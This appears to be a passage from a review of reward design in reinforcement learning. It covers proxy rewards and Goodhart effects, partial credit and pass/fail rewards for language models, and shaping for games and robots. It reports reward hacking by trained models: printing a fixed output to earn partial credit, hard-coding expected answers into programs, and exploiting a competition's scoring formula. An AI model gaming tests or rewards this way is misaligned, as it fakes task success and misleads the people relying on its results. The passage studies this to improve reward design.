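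*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a general version of this explanation. It describes each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The return is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the possible policies fill a shape with flat faces. Training moves through this shape in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true reward fastest, both rewards rise at first. But whenever training reaches a face, it has to turn and continue along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

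They then generated random pairs of rewards in grids, trees and other small artificial environments to measure how often the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. This happened in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments, and was less likely when the angle between the two rewards was smaller. Designers don't choose rewards at random, so the rate in real projects could be higher or lower.

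If the designer can put an upper limit θ on the angle, Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop training once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the proxy's length. In the car example, the angle is 45 degrees and the threshold is 1. The proxy rises by 1.41 per unit of distance until the car reaches the limit and by only 0.45 after that, so training stops at x = 1, just before the harm begins. But the car could have reached x = 1.5 by ignoring the centre of the lane. In their experiments, the rule prevented every fall but gave up an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It also requires the designer to know roughly how wrong the reward is, which is hard to judge when nobody has noticed the error.

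Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose such proxies because they imagine ordinary behaviour and write a reward that works well for it. Among human drivers, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. The reward becomes misleading when training produces behaviour that the designer never considered, such as stopping on a slip road. They call it reward hacking when a proxy correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as normal human driving, but training on the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy does.

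An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how good such a proxy can look. A program produces three kinds of output:

| Output | How often at first | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across the program's initial outputs, the correlation between quality and proxy reward is about 0.88, and average quality is 0.74. A designer who checked 20 of these outputs would have about a two-thirds chance of seeing no C. But C has the highest proxy reward, so enough training makes the program produce only C, and average quality falls to 0.4.

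Laidlaw and colleagues reduce this risk by penalising the agent for moving too far from the base policy. They compare the situations the two policies lead to as well as the actions each policy chooses, because a few unusual actions can take an agent into unfamiliar situations. In tests that included Pan and colleagues' traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators, this worked better than comparing actions alone. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains the agent against a set of rewards that could plausibly be the true one. Both methods need a reasonable base policy, and an agent kept close to it may miss much better behaviour.

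Rare, large errors do the most damage under strong optimisation, but tests on typical behaviour are unlikely to find them because it contains so few. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a result in which selecting for ever higher proxy scores becomes useless, and then harmful, as large errors in the proxy become more common relative to large differences in true quality. This happens because the highest scores come increasingly from errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point, that strong training pushes a large model towards outputs that were rare in the data behind its reward.

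However, a flaw in a proxy doesn't always lead to harm. Theorists call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. Almost every proxy is hackable in this sense, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that one can't tell from the label whether training will produce a beneficial or harmful policy.

Mistakes in a detailed reward are hard to notice partly because they may do little harm until the agent is capable enough. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for an idealised agent, that maximising a proxy leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that even a little information can be useful if the agent's abilities are limited enough. This fits what Pan and colleagues saw on the slip road, where a small network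 merged sensibly and a larger one, trained on the same reward, stopped permanently.

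## Does the same trade-off hold when training language models?

Unlike driving, many tasks for language models have an answer that a program can check. The designer can then reward success alone, without choosing reward weights. This is called an outcome reward because it scores only the final result, while a process reward scores intermediate steps, such as the lines of a proof.

Designers can also give partial credit for a final result that only partly succeeds, such as 0.6 for a program that passes six of ten tests. Papers on language models often call such a reward dense, although it arrives no earlier than a pass/fail reward. In Vastola and Rajan's terms, partial credit makes the reward less sparse spatially, because more answers earn something. A process reward can also reduce sparsity over time.

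### Rewarding only the answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI trained a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with little more than an outcome reward. The model learned with GRPO from questions in mathematics, programming and logic. Its reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between two markers. A rule compared mathematical answers with the known ones, and a compiler and tests checked the code. DeepSeek did not constrain the reasoning itself because it suspected that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover. On AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for school students, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

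The model had a good start. If it had solved every training question 15.6% of the time, 93% of groups of 16 attempts would have contained at least one success.

Even this reward gives some credit to a wrong answer in the right format. If correctness and format are each worth 1, that answer earns 1 and a correct answer in the same format earns 2. This probably did little harm, because using the markers doesn't make a correct answer less likely. Once every answer in a group uses them, the format reward no longer affects how GRPO compares the answers.

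For these questions, DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models, which are neural networks that predict a score, such as how much people would like an answer. It had observed that language models learn to exploit these networks during large-scale training, and retraining the networks takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek did use them for general questions that have no checkable answer, but it added the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

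These are reasons to distrust a learned scorer, whether it rates answers or steps, but they don't apply to process rewards that a rule can check.

### Rewarding the steps

The case for process rewards is that an outcome reward treats every step of an attempt alike. If a model writes nine sound steps and one wrong one, and so gets the wrong answer, training makes all ten steps less likely. If two errors cancel and the answer is right, training makes both errors more likely. These effects tend to average out over many attempts, since sound steps appear more often in successful ones, but only if the model sometimes succeeds. A process reward can credit the nine sound steps immediately.

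The simplest process reward adds up the scores of all the steps. This gives the model a bonus that it can collect repeatedly, like the targets in CoastRunners. Suppose a scorer rates each step between 0 and 1:

| Solution | Sum of scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with five steps at 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Wrong, with four steps at 0.9 and one at 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| The same wrong solution, plus ten lines at 0.95 that restate the question | 13.2 | 0.1 |

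Using the lowest score instead of the sum removes the gain from padding, since an extra step cannot raise the minimum. For the same reason, it can favour writing very little. A single true but useless sentence might score 0.95 and beat the correct solution. Using the minimum also depends on the scorer giving the wrong step a low score.

Tying the step scores to the final result solves the problem of the useless sentence, for example by giving the step reward only when the answer is correct. But a model that never succeeds then gets no reward, so the step reward can't help it find its first correct answer, though it can improve attempts that already succeed.

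Another approach is to count a step as good if it leads to success. *ACE-SQL* (Chen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that answers questions about databases by writing queries in SQL, the standard database language. The model first picks the relevant columns from the database's tables, then writes a query using only those columns. The query can be given an outcome reward based on whether it returns the right result. Rewarding the choice of columns by comparing it with an official solution would miss many valid choices. In the paper's tests, between 19% and 42% of correct queries used a different set of columns, because the same fact can often be found in several ways. *ACE-SQL* therefore records which columns the model's own successful queries use, and rewards the model for choosing the most common set.

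Rewarding the official columns instead lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on a 1,534-question set from the BIRD benchmark, and by 4.1 points on the hard questions. The official columns are a hint about method, like the centre line for the rally car. Using them leads to right answers, but rewarding their use discourages other methods that the model may handle better.

Chen and colleagues also penalize length only when the answer is correct. The reward for a correct answer falls by up to 0.5 as its length grows from 512 to 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). A wrong answer earns nothing at any length, so the model can't gain by giving short wrong answers. It could still gain by trading some accuracy for brevity, since a short answer that is right 60% of the time earns more on average than a very long one that is always right. In practice, this stage of training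 halved the average length and raised accuracy by 1.7 points.

### How much should a wrong answer earn?

Chen and colleagues' reward for choosing columns is all or nothing, because the model has to pick exactly the right set. They compared it with a dense version,

coverage − 0.5 × noise

Coverage is the share of a successful query's columns that the model picked, measured against the successful query that matches best. Noise is the share of the model's picks that no successful query has used. To measure the quality of the picked columns separately, the researchers gave them to another model, which they kept fixed, and checked how many of its queries were correct.

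| Reward for choosing columns | Accuracy of the fixed model | Accuracy of the full system |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 61.5% | 63.6% |
| Dense | 62.3% | 62.1% |
| Exact match only | 64.2% | 65.3% |

The sparse reward improved the choice of columns by 2.7 points and the dense one by only 0.8. The dense reward also made the full system 1.5 points worse than before. On this benchmark, 0.8 points is about 12 questions. Chen and colleagues give one figure for each reward, so some of the difference may be chance.

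They suggest two explanations. First, the dense reward gives a lot of credit for choices that look reasonable but are incomplete. If a query needs five columns, picking four of them earns 0.8, even though the query can't work without the fifth. Second, the two tasks share one network, and for much of training the dense reward produced updates about twice as large as those from the query-writing reward. This may have interfered with learning to write queries.

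The sparse reward had favourable conditions in this experiment. The model had already learned from worked examples, and the training set included only questions it had answered correctly in 2 to 14 of 16 attempts, so every question had some successes to learn from.

Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, report a clearer case of harm from partial credit. They train small language models to solve programming-contest problems in less common languages, such as Lua and Fortran. A program normally earns 1 if it gives the right output on every test and 0 otherwise. In one experiment with Lua, they also gave 0.2 to any program that ran without an error but produced a wrong output. On 105 held-out problems, the success rate was 24.8% with the normal reward, but 13.3% and 15.6% in two runs with partial credit. With partial credit, the models often introduced their answer as a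 "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string, such as "0".

A short calculation shows why. Suppose a genuine attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, crashes with probability c, and otherwise runs but gives a wrong output. On average it earns

p + 0.2(1 − p − c)

Printing "0" earns 0.2 every time. A genuine attempt earns more only if p, the chance of solving the problem, is greater than c/4, where c is the chance that the program crashes. If the model's programs crash 40% of the time, it has to solve the problem more than 10% of the time. Printing "0" earns more on problems that the model almost never solves, which are the ones partial credit is meant to help with.

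The evidence from a second benchmark is much weaker. The model scored 23.0% with the normal reward, and 18.6% and 20.2% with partial credit. But two more runs with the normal reward and the same settings scored 19.9% and 21.6%, so only one partial-credit run falls below the range of the normal-reward runs, and only slightly. The 23.0% run, the highest of the three, also produced the 24.8% score on the held-out problems. The comparison on those problems may therefore slightly favour the normal reward, but the drop of 9 to 11 points is probably too large to be chance.

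Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also found that a pass/fail reward can work even when the model rarely succeeds at first. On the Fortran training problems, their model initially succeeded in 0.09% of attempts. If every problem had been equally hard, only about 3% of groups of 32 attempts would have contained a success. Rewards were zero for the first several steps, but then the model began to learn, and its score on a separate benchmark rose from about 0 to 15%. Training on the same contest problems did not improve two smaller models, perhaps because the problems were too hard for them.

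Partial credit worked better in Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*. They removed two to eight paragraphs from a long document, shuffled them, and trained a model to put them back in order. The correct order earned a reward of 1, and any other arrangement of the same paragraphs earned the fraction of them in the right place. A sparse version rewarded only the correct order. Llama-3.1-8B did about equally well with both rewards on a test of understanding long texts, but Qwen2.5-7B-1M did much worse with the sparse one. Xiao and colleagues suspect that infrequent rewards made Qwen's training unstable.

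A random arrangement of eight paragraphs is completely correct once in 40,320 attempts, but on average it has one paragraph in the right place, which earns 1/8. To earn much more than that, the model has to work out where paragraphs belong. Partial credit here therefore rewards progress on the task, whereas the Lua model could earn 0.2 without reading the problem.

### Why can counting passed tests mislead?

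Giving a program credit for each test it passes can go wrong, even though it seems similar to giving credit for each paragraph in the right place. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this happens because most of a problem's tests tend to be easy. On 53% of the problems in a large set of programming tasks, more than 90% of the tests were so easy that the untrained model passed each one in over 80% of its attempts.

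For example, suppose a problem has 95 easy tests, which 90% of attempts pass, and 5 hard tests, which 5% of attempts pass. If the reward is the share of tests passed, attempts earn about 0.86 on average. A program that passes all the easy tests and none of the hard ones earns 0.95, which is 0.09 above average. Passing the hard tests as well adds only 0.05. Training therefore mostly encourages the model to pass the easy tests more reliably.

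This can also change which model scores best. A model that always passes only the easy tests averages 0.95 without ever solving the problem. A model that solves it in nine attempts out of ten and crashes in the tenth averages 0.9.

Wang and colleagues' method, VeRPO, gives each test j a weight of

wⱼ = exp(−αρⱼ)/(Nⱼ + δ)

where ρⱼ is the share of current attempts that pass the test, and Nⱼ is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate. A higher α puts more weight on hard tests, and δ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Dividing by Nⱼ means that 95 similar tests together count about as much as one.

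With α = 1, the easy tests in the example are worth about 0.41 in total and the hard ones 0.95. The average reward is also about 0.41, so a program that passes only the easy tests is now no better than average, and training doesn't encourage it. A program that passes everything earns 1.36.

VeRPO combines these weighted tests with a pass/fail reward. Wang and colleagues tried different combinations on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and gave the model up to four turns to solve each problem.

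| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail, with standard GRPO | 31.6% |
| Pass/fail, with VeRPO's other changes | 34.7% |
| Share of tests passed | 29.4% |
| Share of tests passed, plus pass/fail | 35.8% |
| VeRPO's weighted tests | 37.6% |
| VeRPO's weighted tests, plus pass/fail | 40.4% |

The full method beats standard GRPO by 8.8 points, but about 3 of those come from changes unrelated to partial credit, such as a preference for solving problems in fewer turns. The weighted tests account for the other 5.8 points.

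With the pass/fail reward, between 60% and 70% of groups were uninformative because every attempt in the group earned the same reward. Counting passed tests reduced this share considerably, but the model solved fewer problems than it did with the pass/fail reward. Training with a more informative reward can evidently lead the model to learn the wrong things.

In *RefineRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had more success with a simpler form of partial credit. They ran the tests in order until one failed, and set the reward to (k/n)², where k is the number of tests passed and n is the total. On 167 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, their model scored 62.7% before this training, 64.2% after training with a pass/fail reward, 68.2% with a linear form of partial credit and 70.4% with the squared form. The ranking was the same on a newer set of 175 problems.

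Squaring gives almost no reward for passing the first few tests. A program that passes 10 of 100 tests earns 0.01, and it would have to pass 45 to earn the 0.2 that the Lua model got for printing "0". But the linear reward also clearly beat pass/fail, so squaring explains only part of the gain. Why partial credit helped here without VeRPO's correction is unclear, because the two studies used different models, training problems and numbers of turns.

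Some models are too weak to produce a program that runs. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, train a model with three billion parameters on Kaggle competitions, where the task is to write a program that makes accurate predictions from data. A program that doesn't produce a valid submission earns −10, plus 0.1 for each milestone it reaches, such as loading the data or training a predictive model. A program that does produce one earns its competition score, which is usually between −1 and 1.

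Average scores rose faster with this partial credit on the three tasks that Yang and colleagues show, and more runs failed to produce any valid submission without it. The milestones together are worth only about half a point, while a valid submission usually earns at least 9 points more than complete failure, so the agent has little incentive to stop at the milestones. A separate copy of the model, which does not learn, inserts the code that reports each milestone, because the agent might otherwise learn to print the reports without doing the work.

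This scale can still reward a valid but very poor submission less than a program that doesn't run. In competitions where a lower score is better, Yang and colleagues reverse the score's sign. On one of these, the untrained model scored 11.48, which would give a reward of −11.48. The model still learned, eventually reaching a score of 1.08.

### Is a pass/fail reward safe?

A pass/fail reward has no partial credit for a model to exploit, but it can still reward a wrong program if the tests miss some cases. This is a common problem in programming contests, where contestants see a few public tests and the judges use many hidden ones. Fu and colleagues gave their trained model up to 16 attempts. It solved 64.7% of the newer problems when it stopped at the first program that passed the public tests, and 67.8% when it kept looking for errors in programs that had already passed.

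A model trained on incomplete tests may learn to pass them without solving the problem. When Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues gave some reward to programs that passed only the public tests, the models were very likely to learn to write the expected answers directly into their programs. Hidden tests make this harder because the model would have to guess the answers, but they don't help with cases nobody thought to test.

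The program that checks the result can also make mistakes. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such agents usually learn from rules that check, for example, whether the application ends in the right state. On a benchmark where people had judged each attempt, only 84% of the attempts that the rules passed were real successes, and the rules passed only 56% of all real successes. Rejecting a good attempt makes the reward sparser, but accepting a bad one is more dangerous because training then makes the failure more likely.

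Wan and colleagues built an automated judge that examines screenshots of each attempt. It recognised 79% of the real successes, but only 74% of the attempts it passed had really succeeded. It missed fewer successes than the rules did, but a larger share of the attempts it passed were failures.

They then trained agents with either the rules or the judge, and used the rules to measure success in both cases, so agents that had merely learned to fool the judge should have scored low. The agents trained on the rules did better on the training tasks, as expected. On new tasks, the agents trained with the judge succeeded 29.8% of the time on average, compared with 26.5% for those trained on the rules. The standard error of this difference is 1.15 points, so it is probably real. The agents trained on the rules may have overfitted to them, as each set had only 12 to 24 tasks. But two other judges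 did worse than the rules when used to train one of the two agents, with success rates of 25% to 26% compared with 30%.

In one group of tasks, which used presentation software, Wan and colleagues also varied how detailed the reward was:

| Reward | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail from the rules | 30.4% |
| Pass/fail from the judge | 35.9% |
| Graded score from the judge | 33.6% |
| Graded score plus average step score from the judge | 38.8% |

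Success rates varied by about 2 points between repeated runs, so the difference between the judge's pass/fail and graded rewards could be chance. Adding step scores to the graded reward raised the success rate by 5.2 points, while keeping the reward pass/fail but replacing the rules with the judge raised it by 5.5. The quality of the test for success seems to have mattered at least as much as how detailed the reward was. The step scores are averaged, so the agent can't accumulate reward by taking more steps.

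Even a perfect test of the answer doesn't measure anything else the designer wants. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was not rewarded for readable reasoning, and its reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the later model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. The company accepted the lower performance because it wanted readable reasoning for its own sake.

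In one Kaggle competition, the task was to find the words in a tweet that express its sentiment. An agent that received no partial credit wrote the competition's scoring formula into its program and searched the test tweets for the phrases that scored best, without using machine learning. Yang and colleagues describe this as exploiting the metric. The reward depended only on the score, so it didn't distinguish this program from a trained model. That might not matter to someone who only wanted the right phrases, but it would to someone who wanted the model.

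Figures on how often released models cheat in tests can't show whether sparse or dense rewards are to blame, because the models also differ in size, training data, the quality of the tests they trained on and the safeguards their makers added. To isolate the effect of reward density, researchers have to train the same model on the same problems and tests, and change only the reward for partial success. The Lua experiment did this, but only with one small model and a few runs.

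### What decides whether partial credit helps?

The studies of partial credit differ mainly in how often the model could succeed at the start and in how easily it could earn credit without solving the task:

| Study | Successes available at the start | Easiest partial credit | Effect compared with the sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues | Some | 0.2 for printing a fixed string | Harmful |
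| Chen and colleagues | Many, because the questions were selected for this | Most of the reward for an incomplete set of columns | Harmful |
| Wang and colleagues, share of tests passed | Some | Most of the reward for passing the easy tests | Slightly harmful when used alone |
| Xiao and colleagues | Many with two paragraphs, few with eight | 1/8 on average for a random order of eight paragraphs | Neutral for one model, helpful for the other |
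| Fu and colleagues | Many | Almost nothing for the first few tests | Helpful |
| Yang and colleagues | Few | Half a point, with 9 or more for a valid submission | Helpful |

As with shaped rewards for robots, partial credit usually helps less if the model already succeeds fairly often. Fu and colleagues' result is an exception, since their model solved most of the benchmark problems before training and still gained from partial credit. If the model almost never succeeds, partial credit can make learning possible, but this is also when the model is most likely to exploit an easy way to earn it. In the harmful cases, the model could get a substantial reward without coming much closer to a complete solution.

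The quality of the tests matters under either kind of reward. VeRPO weights the same tests that a pass/fail reward uses, so a program that passes them all without solving the problem gets the full reward under both.

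## How do designers decide how much to encode?

A program can check many of a language model's answers, but most designers either have no program to check their agent's work or find that the agent learns nothing from a pass/fail reward. They must then decide how much of their own knowledge to put in the reward. They disagree about how much, partly because they have different views of what a reward is for.

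### A description of the task or a training tool?

Two standard textbooks treat the reward as a description of the task. Russell and Norvig, whom Knox and colleagues quote, advise designers to measure what they want the agent to achieve, not how they think it should behave. Sutton and Barto agree, and suggest putting knowledge about good behaviour into the agent's initial policy or value function rather than the reward.

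The designer's idea of the right method may be wrong or become outdated. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives the example of a grid where the agent gets a reward of −1 for each step that doesn't lead towards the goal. This works as long as the designer knows which steps those are. If the goal moves, the agent still learns to go to the old location, whereas a reward of −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal remains correct.

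A reward for outcomes alone is also easier to interpret. If a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, the expected return is the probability of winning. If every step earns -1, the expected return is the negative of the average number of steps to the goal. Anyone can judge whether either quantity is what they want to optimize, but it is hard to say what a weighted sum of twelve terms measures.

Sutton and Barto don't always follow their own advice. Booth and colleagues point out that one agent in Sutton and Barto's textbook gets an exploration bonus that grows with the time since it last tried an action.

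A designer who has to deliver a working robot may see the reward as a training tool. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) defines reward design as finding the reward that, with a given learning algorithm, trains the agent that scores highest on a given task metric. Under this definition, the reward can rank some policies wrongly as long as training never leads to the bad ones.

The definition comes from Singh, Lewis and Barto, who also invented the Hungry Thirsty task. Booth and colleagues report that the best reward they found for training their agent on one version of the task was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5]. It gives a higher reward for being fed and thirsty than for being fed and not thirsty, which makes no sense as a description of the task. Such rankings depend heavily on the algorithm and its settings, so a reward chosen because it trains one agent well may not suit another.

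Knox and colleagues take a third position, which allows shaping but keeps it separate from the task reward. The designer first writes a reward that describes the task, then adds a shaping reward if the agent needs one, and reports both returns. They argue that this makes problems easier to diagnose. If the shaped return rises while the task return falls, the shaping reward is leading the agent away from the task. If neither rises, the agent isn't learning. The two rewards can also have different discount factors. However, the designer needs a task reward good enough to stand alone, which is hard to write if the goal includes making a robot move naturally.

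These positions are closer than they look, because Knox's list of safe shaping methods includes training on shaped rewards inside a larger program that selects agents by the unshaped one, which is close to what Ma and colleagues do. The choice probably depends most on whether the deployed agent is the one the designer tested. A strange reward can produce a good controller, and engineers can test that controller thoroughly before they use it. But the reward itself has to be right if they plan to retrain the controller later with more computing power or a better algorithm.

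### Winning at chess and winning at Dota 2

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go from the results of games against itself, with no reward for capturing pieces or holding territory. The rules of these games already define success, and losing a game uses up only computing time. Playing against itself also kept wins from being rare, because two equally strong players each win half of the games that don't end in a draw. A win-or-loss result is most informative when both outcomes are equally likely. AlphaZero also searched through possible moves during training, which gave it better games to learn from.

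OpenAI chose a shaped reward for OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a game lasts about 20,000 steps, compared with roughly 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. OpenAI added rewards based on what human players generally consider good play, to make it easier for the agents to learn which actions mattered.

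Each hero earns 5 for a win, 6 for a destroyed enemy barracks and 0.006 for each unit of gold, and loses 1 for dying. Some terms correct for others. For example, killing an enemy hero carries a penalty of 0.6 because the gold and experience from the kill already bring a large reward.

With rewards like these, an agent might prefer collecting gold to winning. The design limits this in two ways:

- Each hero's reward falls by the average reward of the enemy team, so gold that both teams collect at the same rate earns nothing overall.
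- Every reward except the one for winning shrinks by 40% for each ten minutes of play. After half an hour, a barracks is worth 1.3 and a win is still worth 5.

Berner and colleagues introduced the second rule because heroes become so powerful late in the game that the rewards from that stage would otherwise outweigh all the earlier ones. They modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but say that its guarantees don't apply.

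They wrote the reward once, at the start of the project, and made only minor tweaks to it. But two other changes moved the agents' objective closer to winning as a team. One was to a setting called team spirit, τ, which determines how much the heroes share their rewards:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is what hero i earned and ρ̄ is the team's average. If one hero earns 1 and the others earn nothing, that hero receives 0.76 at τ = 0.3, while all five receive 0.2 at τ = 1. OpenAI Five began training at τ = 0.3, which gave each hero clearer feedback on its own actions, and ended at τ = 1. OpenAI also lengthened the horizon, the time over which agents count future rewards, from 60 to 840 seconds. This raised the weight of a win ten minutes away from almost nothing to about half that of an immediate win.

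Berner and colleagues measured progress with TrueSkill, a rating based on games against a fixed pool of opponents, so that they would not mistake a rise in shaped reward for a rise in skill. Random play scores 0, a simple hand-written program scores about 100, and the version that beat the champions scored 254.

They also ran an experiment that rewarded the agent only for winning or losing. To their surprise, the agent reached 155, although it needed far more experience than an agent with the shaped reward. It seemed weaker early in the game but learned to coordinate fights later on. Shaping may therefore not have been strictly necessary, but the experiment was too small to show which reward would eventually produce the stronger player.

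### Robots with twenty terms or with five

A walking robot has no wins or losses to reward, so designers need other measures of success. Speed is easy to measure, but they also want the robot to stay upright, move smoothly and avoid damage. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewards for humanoid robots often have more than 20 terms, including terms for posture, joint positions and foot placement.

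Some of these reward terms make up for faults elsewhere in the system. *OmniRetarget* (2025), which trains robots to imitate recorded human movements, notes that earlier projects added terms for details such as foot contact time because their recordings contained errors. With cleaner recordings, it needs only five reward terms. The designers still supply knowledge of how people move, but they do so through the recordings rather than through extra reward terms.

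Simulation makes rewards with many terms practical because engineers can train thousands of simulated robots at once, without damage from falls, then adjust a weight and try again. But each added term makes tuning harder. Testing three values for each weight requires 19,683 combinations for nine weights and about 3.5 billion for 20, so designers of rewards with many terms leave most combinations untested.

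Seo and colleagues therefore add a reward term only if the robot needs it, and end up with fewer than ten. They reward the robot for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, lifting its feet and not falling. They also penalise extreme joint positions, badly placed feet, a tilted torso and jerky commands, and they increase these penalties gradually as the robot learns to stay upright longer. Several of these terms are still hints about how to walk, so even this short reward includes some shaping.

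With this reward, two types of humanoid robot learned to walk over rough ground in 15 minutes on one graphics card, and the trained policies also worked on real robots. Nearly the same terms worked for both robots and for three learning algorithms, which is good evidence that the reward wasn't tuned to just one robot or algorithm. But Seo and colleagues don't compare it with a 20-term reward under the same conditions, and much of the speed came from faster algorithms and parallel simulation.

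A designer may also keep a reward simple so that a real robot can calculate it. A humanoid can't easily measure its own speed without external cameras, so *STRIDE* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) instead rewards it for following a commanded pattern of acceleration, which its onboard motion sensor can measure. In simulation, two humanoids learned to walk from 14 minutes of experience. That is much less experience than in the work of Seo and colleagues, where thousands of robots practised at once for 15 minutes of computing time. Bohlinger and Peters also used an efficient algorithm and exploited the robot's left-right symmetry, so the reward alone doesn't explain the fast learning.

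### Letting a language model write the reward

Eureka, the system that Ma and colleagues built, automates the whole cycle of writing, testing and revising a reward:

1. The language model GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, without the existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. The system trains an agent on each one and scores it on the task metric.
3. GPT-4 receives the best reward, its score and a summary of how each term changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

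Eureka repeats this for five rounds and starts afresh five times, so it trains 400 agents for each task. On 83% of the 29 simulated robot tasks, its rewards beat those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. The human rewards had some advantage in this comparison, because engineers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings to suit those rewards. Leaving out the summary of the individual terms lowered Eureka's average score by 28.6% on one group of tasks.

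When GPT-4 started from a human reward, the result was better than both the human reward and Eureka's usual one in all the tasks tested. Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them. But a good reward wasn't always enough. A simulated hand learned to spin a pen only after it had practised turning the pen to random positions, and it didn't complete a single cycle when it trained on spinning from the start.

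Other systems vary the method. Text2Reward also takes suggestions from people. It matched or beat expert rewards on most of 17 tasks, according to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026). *RF-Agent* (2026) organises the search as a tree of reward functions. *RDA* (2026) examines images of the agent's behaviour because the numerical summaries that Eureka uses may not show why the agent failed.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* examines the mistakes in such rewards. It tests a smaller language model on simple grid worlds, with ten training runs for each entry in this table:

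| Task | No shaping | Model's first attempt | After up to three revisions | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key, open a door, reach a goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Find a key and search locked rooms | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Cross a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Find a goal in four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The language model's rewards helped in the task with clear subgoals, where the agent rarely succeeded without shaping. In the other two tasks, the agent did worse with them than with no shaping. One reward for the first task gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time.

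Before each revision, the system trained an agent briefly and looked for warning signs, such as a high shaped reward with a low success rate. It passed these to the language model along with a list of common mistakes. The list seems to account for much of the improvement. On the second task, revision reached 86.7% with the full feedback, 70.7% with only the list and the scores, and 11.5% with only the scores. When three language models were also given the list and a complete description of the simulator for their first attempt, revision no longer clearly improved the results of any of them.

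### Does automation remove the overfitting?

Automated search is still trial and error, but much faster. The experts Booth and colleagues watched tried about four rewards each, while Eureka trains 400 agents per task. Eureka selects rewards by the task metric, so it discards any whose agents walk in circles. But testing so many rewards also makes it more likely to pick one that did well by luck. If 16 rewards are equally good and chance moves each score by about 5 percentage points, the highest-scoring one will look about 9 points better than it is.

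In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) tested an automated search that used no language model. Each candidate reward gave the agent bonuses for seeing something new, picking things up, dropping them and opening doors or boxes, and the search adjusted twelve numbers that set the size and frequency of these bonuses. Candidates were scored by the agent's average success rate during training. The three best rewards from a search that concentrated on promising candidates scored between 0.68 and 0.71, but only between 0.50 and 0.60 in new training runs. Lucky scores in the search are a likely reason for the drop, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the three best rewards from a purely random search did slightly better in their new runs.

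The selected reward also helped on a task not used in the search, although the agent reliably solved it in only 4 of 20 runs. With a reward based on events hand-picked for that task, the agent succeeded in all 20. Metoyer then added an action, absent during the search, that instantly satisfied all of the agent's artificial needs and so earned it a reward. The agent's average on one task fell from 0.829 to 0.136. Selecting rewards by the task metric had not protected against this loophole because none of the tested agents could have found it.

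The search can also fit a reward to one algorithm. Ma and colleagues do this deliberately. They tell GPT-4 how training went, citing as one reason the finding that rewards suit particular algorithms, and they use the same algorithm and settings for each task's final tests. This is reasonable for training one good agent, but it doesn't show that the reward would work with another algorithm. *MLREF* (2026), a later system, trains agents for 3,000 rounds during its search and for 20,000 once it has chosen a reward. The longest training therefore probably comes after the reward has stopped changing, as in driving research.

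The result of an automated search for reward functions depends on the metric used to score them. Ma and colleagues replaced the usual automatic feedback with a person who watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to improve. The resulting agent ran a little more slowly, but a large majority of 20 people preferred its more stable gait, so the original metric had evidently left out something they cared about.

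### Treating the written reward as evidence

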